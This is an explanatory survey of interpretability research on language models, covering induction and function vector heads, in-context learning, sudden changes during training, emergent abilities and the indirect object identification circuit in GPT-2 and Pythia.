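Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by each score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads had higher induction scores than roughly 90 to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high by function vector score.

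They then tested few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly after seeing a handful of examples. Each prompt contained ten examples and a question, and each of the 19 tasks had 100 prompts. They ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating function vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, which in turn reduced it more than ablating random heads.

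Because the scores are correlated, some of that harm could have come from heads that do both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way did about as much damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap widened with model size. In Pythia-70M, ablating either kind had a similar effect.

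The result for Pythia-70M may be due more to missing function vectors than to strong induction. Function vector scores were very low in that model, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small for function vector heads to emerge. The trend with size appeared in the ablations but not in the scores, which were highest in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B and low in Llama 2.

The comparison also somewhat favours function vector heads. A head's function vector score measures its effect on answers to few-shot prompts, which is close to what the ablation tests, while its induction score only measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, but a ranking by causal effect should still find heads that matter more than those found by a ranking based on attention patterns. This bias is present at every size, so it does not easily explain why the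 gap grows with model size.

Ablating heads as a group can hide individual effects that cancel out. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function vector heads in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Ablating the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. On one task in Pythia-410M, ablating the supporting heads lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.25 nats, ablating the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and ablating both left it almost unchanged. The same could in principle happen with induction heads, so a near-zero effect from ablating a group does not prove that each head in it has no effect.

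### Two meanings of in-context learning

The claims of Olsson and colleagues and of Yin and Steinhardt seem to contradict each other because the first team measured a difference in loss and the second measured few-shot accuracy. Olsson and colleagues knew that "in-context learning" could refer to either. They chose the loss difference because it does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot accuracy on average.

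"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports that once induction heads had formed, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about 0.4 nats in nearly every model, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted tokens better throughout the text, but they gained most of this advantage within the first ten tokens, before the interval that the measure covers. Few-shot ability generally improves with size, so a measure that is about the same for a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model is unlikely to track it.

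Yin and Steinhardt measured both few-shot accuracy and the loss difference in the same models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected the loss difference more than ablating function vector heads did, while the opposite was true for few-shot accuracy. The gap between the two effects on the loss difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither ablation had much more effect than ablating random heads. This fits poorly with the earlier ablations in small models by Olsson and colleagues, although they trained their own models and removed heads one at a time.

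Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the ablations with exclusion on three models built to a 3-billion-parameter design and found the same split in all three. Their results also help explain the split. Beyond the first few tokens of a text, ablating function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, so subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another removes most of that damage. The damage from ablating induction heads grew with position, so it remains in the difference. The loss difference therefore makes induction heads look more important, relative to function vector heads, than the loss itself does. In the standard model, function vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for predicting late tokens.

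All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The standard model had 36 layers. The grown model started with four layers and added more during training by copying blocks of its own layers. The looped model ran one block of eight layers twice, so it had fewer distinct parameters. When Kapl and colleagues ablated a larger share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. How much a model relies on induction therefore depends partly on how its layers were built.

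### The case for induction heads in larger models

The choice of measure cannot explain every disagreement. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) also measured few-shot accuracy, and they found large effects in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B when they ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest scores for induction-like attention. In one task, the model had to decide whether letters followed a pattern such as "Q A Q A" and answer "Foo" or "Bar". In others, it had to label pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal.

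| Task and number of examples | Model | Accuracy, intact | Top 1% of induction heads ablated | Top 3% of induction heads ablated | Random 3% of heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters, 10 | Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repeated letters, 10 | InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 | Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
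| Word pairs, two labels, 10 | InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 | Llama-3-8B | 78.3% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 | InternLM2-20B | 77.3% | 67.9% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Guessing between two labels gives 50% accuracy, so Llama-3-8B almost completely lost the ability to learn the letter pattern. Results were similar on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B judged whether a sentence was subjective, ablating 1% of heads removed 64% of the benefit it got from ten examples, compared with 12% when the heads were chosen at random.

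Yin and Steinhardt reply that some of the ablated heads were probably also function vector heads, since Crosbie and Shutova did not exclude them. Yin and Steinhardt had seen a similar effect in their own models, and it largely vanished when they excluded function vector heads. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it on either of Crosbie and Shutova's models, and their own largest model had 7 billion parameters.

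In another experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Accuracy usually fell by nearly as much as with full ablation in Llama-3-8B, and by even more in InternLM2-20B. The heads clearly depend on this attention pattern. But Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, which are the tokens that follow the inputs. Blocking attention to them would probably disable a function vector head too, so the experiment does not distinguish the two kinds of head.

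The choice of tasks may also contribute. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the right answer is a label that normally appears in the examples, so a head can produce it by copying. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as antonyms, the answer is a word that is not in the prompt.

Some heads in larger models are neither ordinary induction heads nor function vector heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines off-by-one addition, in which examples such as "1 + 1 = 3" show the model that it should add one to the true sum. The circuit resembles an induction circuit, but its heads supply the operation "+1" where an ordinary induction head would supply a token. The same groups of heads appeared in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and less clearly in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. None of the heads that supply the operation were among the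 function vector heads. The induction circuit first seen in toy transformers may therefore survive in larger models in a form that carries more abstract content, and a test that scores heads only on repeated random tokens could miss it.

### Induction heads that turn into function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion training tokens), and function vector heads at about step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion). Induction scores then levelled off or fell slightly, while function vector scores kept rising until the end. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when the induction heads appeared and continued to improve long afterwards.

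Many of the heads that became function vector heads began with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. During training, their induction scores fell and their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

This is the main evidence for their conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to function vectors, but the conjecture does not explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. They also consider that the changing heads may do both jobs, and that the induction score falls only because the heads' attention is now divided among more uses. Ablating function vector heads with low induction scores still reduces few-shot accuracy substantially, which is evidence against the idea that these heads need induction as an ingredient. Removing induction heads during training, to see whether function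 vector heads still form, would test the conjecture more directly. If the conjecture is correct, a researcher who studied only Pythia-70M would describe an early stage correctly but miss what usually follows it.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Other toy-model research led to a different explanation. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) and Akyürek and colleagues (2023) studied transformers on regression problems. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ from a hidden linear function, followed by a new input x. The two groups proposed that the model learns the function by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, but does so in its activations while its parameters stay fixed.

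The simplest case shows why this is possible. Start with weights w = 0 and take one step of size η to reduce the squared error ½ Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². The new weights are w = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for the new input is

ŷ = w·x = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

An attention head without softmax computes this when x is the query, the xᵢ are the keys and the yᵢ are the values. One attention layer can therefore perform one step of gradient descent, and additional layers can perform more steps.

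Kapl and colleagues, who include von Oswald, describe these results as applying to restricted regression settings. Besides being larger than these toy models, a language model learns from ordinary text rather than an endless supply of regression problems, and its attention normally includes the softmax. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested the idea on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by comparing the effects of putting examples in the prompt and training the model on examples by gradient descent. The order of the examples affected the two methods differently, and the methods changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an unproven hypothesis for real language models. Because the toy models were also trained on a different task, this test does not show whether size contributes to the discrepancy.

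## Whether abilities appear suddenly during training at every size

Olsson and colleagues based much of their case for induction heads on timing. A language model's loss usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly. In their models with more than one layer, the loss curve steepened again for a short stretch early in training, which left a visible bump. During this stretch, induction heads formed and the models gained over 75% of their final in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, meaning a sudden change in behaviour or mechanism.

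Researchers who study small models rely on sudden changes during training to link mechanisms to abilities, because a mechanism and an ability that appear at the same moment are probably connected. That inference is weaker if the changes are more gradual in large models. Sudden changes are also a safety concern, since a dangerous ability might appear with little warning.

### The induction bump

The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so most new abilities barely affect it. Olsson and colleagues expect that even learning arithmetic would make only a microscopic difference to the loss curve. Induction has a visible effect because it helps wherever text repeats itself. During the bump, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They became worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first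 appears, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump.

The team could follow the change closely in models with one to six layers, which trained on about 10 billion tokens with a snapshot roughly every 50 million. The change took place between about one and three billion tokens, a span of some 40 snapshots. It looked the same in small models the team trained only on books. The only scheduled change in the training settings that overlapped with it was in the learning rate, which was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens.

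The evidence is much coarser for the series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, because the team saved a snapshot only each time the number of training steps doubled. One snapshot was at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion or later. Olsson and colleagues place the change between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so each model has at most one snapshot in that range. The change could therefore have taken a few hundred million tokens or several billion. The snapshots show that large models change at about the same time as small ones, but not whether they change as suddenly.

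### Grokking in toy models and in pretraining

Olsson and colleagues compared the induction bump to grokking, another sudden change during training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then starts to get new examples right long after its training loss has levelled off. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2021 in toy models trained on small sets of artificial problems, such as modular addition.

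Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute grokking to competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Training minimises

prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the network's parameters and α sets the strength of a penalty on large ones, called weight decay. The generalising circuit forms slowly, but it can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Once it exists, training can reduce the total by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit, and performance on new examples rises.

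On this account, grokking depends on the amount of training data. Each additional example makes memorising less efficient, while the generalising circuit can stay the same, so the two are equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues confirmed two predictions of this account. When they continued training a network that had already grokked on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorising. Near the critical size, a network improved late in training but reached only 83% accuracy on new examples.

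Grokking is not guaranteed even in toy settings. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a single run in which a transformer trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations. It reached about 98% accuracy on the kinds of problem it had seen but stayed at 0% on a combination of numbers left out of its training.

Grokking is harder to define in a language model, because pretraining goes through most texts only about once and has no matching set of test examples. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for it in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They then compared memorisation with the model's accuracy on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

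Li and colleagues found no moment at which the whole of OLMoE grokked. Different groups of texts reached a stable loss at different times, and accuracy on related questions improved some time afterwards. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorised later. They call this pattern local grokking. It suggests how a single sudden change in a toy model could become staggered changes in a large one. But OLMoE also differs from the toy models in architecture, data and number of passes over the data, so the result does not isolate the effect of size.

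Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint at which the model began to answer them consistently correctly, so the grouping itself partly produces the jump in each group's accuracy. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. The results may therefore not reflect pretraining alone.

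Muckatira and colleagues used sentence pairs from the grammar test BLiMP, in which only one sentence of each pair is grammatical. A model is right if it gives that sentence the higher probability. For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that contains the error and the words needed to notice it, and checked whether either version of the phrase occurred in the training text. In models with 60 million parameters, accuracy reached 80% earlier for phrases that occurred in the training text than for phrases that did not. This held for five of the six grammatical rules that met their selection criteria. The delays were longer than random divisions of the same examples would usually produce.

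The pattern was broadly the same at 35 and 130 million parameters, with delays that varied by rule and by model size. These sizes are too close together to tell much about the effect of scale. The models had also been trained on only about 200 million tokens, far fewer than the induction bump requires. The comparison with random divisions does not rule out the simpler explanation that phrases found in the text are easier because they contain more common words.

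### What a blurred change would look like

The claim that phase changes blur in larger models could mean that individual components take longer to form. For example, a head's attention pattern might develop over ten billion tokens instead of one billion. It could also mean that every component still forms abruptly but at different times, so that only the total loss is smooth. Neither interpretation describes how abilities differ between model sizes. A model could lack an ability that a slightly larger model has, even if the larger model acquired it gradually during training.

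Measuring sharpness is also difficult. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, locate the break in a curve *f* at the time *t* that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is the change in slope over an interval Δ. Every curve has a sharpest bend, however gentle, so the formula gives the time of a break without establishing that the change was abrupt. The choice of axis matters too. On a logarithmic axis, a change between 100 and 200 billion tokens looks as narrow as one between one and two billion.

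### Previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia

Trott measured how previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on, form in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds of each. For a text of *n* tokens, the score of a head is the average share of attention that each token gives to the one before it:

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ A(i, i − 1), for i = 2 to n.

Trott recorded the highest score of any head at each checkpoint. This score rose at around step 1,000, or two billion tokens, in all four sizes, and one curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation. The differences between sizes were small but systematic. In larger models, the score began to rise earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. If components formed more gradually in larger models, the score should have risen less steeply.

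The steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean that the rise was shorter. Trott calculated the slope by fitting a straight line to the scores at all checkpoints, against the logarithm of the training step, so a higher peak makes it steeper even if the rise takes just as long. Most of the checkpoints are from the first 1,000 steps and only a few are from the remaining 142,000, so they give little information about how long the rise lasted. The measurements cover only attention patterns, in models with up to 410 million parameters. They are evidence against simple blurring among small models, but they don't show what happens in models with billions of parameters.

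### Abrupt changes inside a smooth loss curve

If a network learns only one task, a change in one component can show in the total loss. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer trained to choose the right label from its prompt. It first learned to pick at random between the two labels in the prompt. Then its loss suddenly fell to almost zero as induction circuits formed. A language model learns many things at once, so even a sudden improvement in one of them may not show in the total loss.

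Chen and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT model, which predicts missing words from the words on both sides, with three random seeds. In each run, the loss dropped steeply between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. During this drop, some attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, and shortly afterwards the model's accuracy on BLiMP rose sharply.

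To test whether the ability depended on these heads, Chen and colleagues trained other models with an extra term in the loss:

L = L(prediction) + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where γ is the highest attention weight between two grammatically linked words and a positive λ penalises it. With the penalty in place throughout, the sharp rise in grammatical ability never came. Applying it only for the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while, so the penalty is not harmful in every case. This is better evidence of a causal link than timing alone, but it comes from one model size.

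Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden changes are common but cancel out in the average. If a model acquires hundreds of skills, each abruptly but at a different time, the sum of all these drops is a smooth curve. To find them, Kangaslahti and colleagues look at the loss on individual tokens and divide each change in it among different directions in parameter space. When the parameters move from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, the part of the change due to movement along a direction *b* is approximately

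⟨b, ∇L⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩,

to which they add a correction for curvature. They then group tokens whose loss falls at the same time along the same direction.

They tested this on a three-layer model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the positions of the digits, but it did not isolate the cases where the model has to carry a 1. Those cases made up at most 51% of any group, compared with up to 97% under the new method. About 36% of the new groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia had similar hidden breakthroughs for particular grammatical constructions.

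A larger model that learns more skills should have a smoother total loss curve, even if each skill still appears abruptly. A smooth curve is therefore poor evidence that a large model's mechanisms form gradually. Kangaslahti and colleagues have not shown that large models contain such hidden breakthroughs, because they used their method only on small ones. The method requires a lot of computation and very frequent checkpoints.

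None of these studies shows a phase change that is sharp in a small model and gradual in a larger one, and none tracks the same change through closely spaced checkpoints in both. The public Pythia checkpoints are also too sparse to do this, with only three between one and five billion tokens (steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000). A proper test would require retraining models of several sizes, with frequent checkpoints and more than one seed. Training could stop after the first few billion tokens, which is less than 2% of a full Pythia run.

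### Sudden abilities from one size to the next

Most of the public debate about sudden abilities concerns model size. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the small models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

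Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and scores a point only if all *n* tokens are right. Its expected accuracy is pⁿ, while the expected number of wrong tokens is n(1 − p). The table shows how both change as *p* rises in equal steps.

| Accuracy per token (p) | Exact match, 5 tokens (p⁵) | Exact match, 10 tokens (p¹⁰) | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
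|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but accuracy on ten-token answers stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look even more abrupt, because a model whose true accuracy is 0.1% will usually score zero on 100 questions.

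Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy jumped with size when the answers had four or five digits, but the models improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit.

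The same arithmetic applies to a single model during training, where *p* rises with training time instead of model size. It cannot explain the induction bump, because Olsson and colleagues measured the bump in the loss, which changes smoothly with the probability of each token. Chen and colleagues also found that the two changes they reported remained when they used continuous measures.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already reported three tasks in which performance jumped between model sizes under every available measure, including ones that give partial credit instead of requiring an exact match. This is only a partial answer, because Schaeffer and colleagues class one of those measures, a version of ROUGE, among those that can produce artificial jumps.

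A different reply is that the measure that shows a jump may be the one that matters, since a calculation with one wrong digit is still wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, too late to help predict it. This is a fair objection to using smooth measures for forecasting, but it does not show that anything sudden happened inside the model.

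Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through 2.5 to 3 trillion training tokens. On four tests, including MMLU's exam questions and a set of school mathematics problems, all three models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well. These results suggest that size matters mainly because larger models reach a given loss sooner.

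Du and colleagues still found the turning point on MMLU and a similar Chinese test when they used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, began to improve before the threshold, although they argue that this does not necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task. Performance rose gradually after the threshold, so the result is better evidence for a delayed start than for a sudden jump. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all, and they consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism.

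### What random seeds add

Most studies of model size train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds on addition problems of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit problems. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that had learned to handle longer problems and one for those that had not. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

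As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose much more gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. The distribution itself changed abruptly in one way, because highly successful runs appeared only once a model had at least three layers or two heads per layer. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

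Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, but the induction bump is unlikely to be due to chance because it appeared in every ordinary model with more than one layer. Chance is a more serious concern for claims that an ability first appears at a particular size.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained models. They made 80 versions of each Qwen2.5 model by resetting its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained each version further on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters by score, and those in the lower cluster failed even to answer in multiple-choice format. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better, so the larger model relearned the format more reliably. However, the 80 versions of each model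 shared almost all of their pretrained parameters, so they probably varied less than 80 separately trained models would.

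## The indirect object circuit: the same algorithm in different attention heads

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification because in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the missing word, Mary, is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject. Since Wang and colleagues published their circuit for GPT-2 small, other researchers have looked for it in GPT-2 medium, Pythia and other models, so the circuit is one of the best available tests of whether an algorithm found in a small model also exists in larger ones.

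The task can be done in three steps: collect all the names so far (John, Mary, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the 26 heads in their circuit carry out these steps.

### How the 26 heads work together

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching limited to one route through the model. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, but let the change reach only the logits or certain later heads. This separates heads that write the answer from heads that only influence those heads.

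The computation starts at the second "John", where two kinds of head detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, attend to the token after it, "and". An induction head would normally promote "and" as the next token, but here its output marks the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in these heads' outputs from other prompts. The logit difference fell almost as much as when they patched the next group of heads directly if the first occurrence was in a different position, but it barely changed if only the name was different.

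Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then carry this information to the final "to". They put about half of their attention on the second "John" and write a signal that makes the next group of heads attend less to "John". The signal contains the name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position has the larger effect.

Three name mover heads attend from "to" back to the names and copy the names they attend to. On average, 59% of their attention goes to "Mary". When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The name movers also copy names in general. In over 95% of tests, a name that a name mover attended to was among the five tokens it promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

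Two negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when a prediction is wrong. Another eight heads, the backup name movers, normally contribute little. When the team ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers, and one tends to copy the subject's name. The remaining nine heads in the circuit are the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads.

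### What the circuit leaves out

The circuit's faithfulness of 87% tells us less than it seems to, because a simpler version without the backup and negative heads came about as close to the full model's average logit difference. Wang and colleagues also tested completeness, by ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checking whether both lost the same amount. The losses were similar when they ablated random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose ablation left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the full model's original logit difference. The circuit also covers only attention. They left the MLP layers running in all these tests, and the model could not do the task when they ablated every MLP layer after the first.

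The three-step algorithm gives no answer when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues created such prompts by inserting a sentence like "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. As the team reported, their explanation had helped them find this weakness. But the model still favored the right name in more than three quarters of these prompts, although the algorithm would have discarded both names.

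The heads may explain this better than the algorithm does. The signal that reaches the name movers depends on where the S-inhibition heads attend, and in these prompts they attend to both the second "John" and the second "Mary". If "John" still gets more of their attention, the model can predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not claim to understand these cases. The three steps summarize what the heads do on one kind of prompt, so finding that another model follows the same steps is weaker evidence than finding the same connections between its heads.

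The circuit also explains the model's successes much better than its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the 26-head circuit with the full model one prompt at a time. With the other heads replaced by their averages, the circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. On most of the remaining prompts, the circuit gave the right answer. They then searched for omitted heads that would restore the errors. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75% on new prompts, and agreement on the prompts the model got right barely fell. Something outside the published circuit therefore causes most of the mistakes, but the circuit's average error is still small because the model rarely makes them.

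*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) reports that the circuit differs most from the full model when the object is romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace.

GPT-2 small's failure rate depends heavily on the prompts and the scoring. In the blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm tested the model on all of the roughly 9 million sentences that can be made from one set of the original templates, names, places and objects. The model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one in 1.35% of them. Lisa was the giver in many of the failures. When Lisa gave something to Katie, the average logit difference was 0.02, compared with about 1.8 for other recipients.

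Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model generated was the right name. GPT-2 small scored 79.7% on 300 prompts. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys", but on 7.5% of the others. This scoring counts any continuation that is not a name as a failure, so the model may not have confused the two people. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that a sparse autoencoder feature for cryptographic keys, which was active on these prompts, caused the failures, but removing it did not help.

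### GPT-2 medium and a second task

Larger GPT-2 models make fewer of these mistakes. On the same 9 million sentences, ronakrm found error rates of 0.044% for GPT-2 medium and 0.064% for GPT-2 large. The larger models could be using the same circuit more reliably or using a different one. Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium and found that only a few heads directly affected the answer, as in the small model. But some of these heads did not attend to the names, which suggested more complicated behaviour.

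Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, did the full analysis on GPT-2 medium and found every class of head from the original circuit. The heads are in different places, but information still passes from duplicate-token and induction heads to inhibition heads, which steer the heads that copy names. The main difference is that the negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names, while the one active negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John". This head lowers the logit of "John", which helps the model choose the correct name, and it was the most important single contributor to the logit difference.

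Merullo and colleagues then tested whether they could use the circuit to predict something about another task. Each prompt in this task lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

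The model used much of the same circuit, with 25 of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks (78%) in common. Duplicate-token and induction heads detected that "pencil" had occurred before, and mostly the same mover heads copied a colour to the output. Between these steps, three "content gatherer" heads passed the mover heads information about which object the question referred to. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these three heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%. They took the name "content gatherer" from a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model where heads with a similar role had been found.

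The heads that did not overlap may explain why the model did badly on the colour task. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours about equally and so gave the mover heads no useful signal. If inhibition and copying work together, as the name task suggests, then directing the inhibition heads to the wrong colours should make the mover heads attend to the correct one.

Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong. As predicted, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

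| Heads that Merullo and colleagues redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy on the colour task |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so the intervention tests the mechanism and is not a way to improve the model's performance on the task. The result for the negative head is also unsurprising, since that head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The inhibition heads provide stronger evidence because they work mostly by changing what other heads do.

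An explanation from GPT-2 small thus led to a correct prediction about a different task in a different model. But this is a modest test of whether the explanation holds in larger models, because GPT-2 medium is only about three times the size of GPT-2 small and shares its design and training data. Merullo and colleagues speculate that in GPT-2 medium the information about the question arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. A deeper model might have more inhibition heads in later layers and so not need the repair.

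### The circuit in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues covered a much wider range of sizes, searching for circuits for four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at every published checkpoint. Besides the name task, the models had to match a pronoun to a person's gender, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

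Path patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they used an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For each connection from a component *u* to a later component *v*, it estimates how much the loss would change if *v* received *u*'s output from a corrupted prompt, here one in which Mary is the giver:

score(u → v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ḡᵥ,

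where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of *u* on the normal and corrupted prompts, and ḡᵥ is the gradient of the loss at the input to *v*, averaged over several points between the two prompts. The number of runs this takes does not grow with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues then kept the connections with the largest scores, in either direction, and looked for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance.

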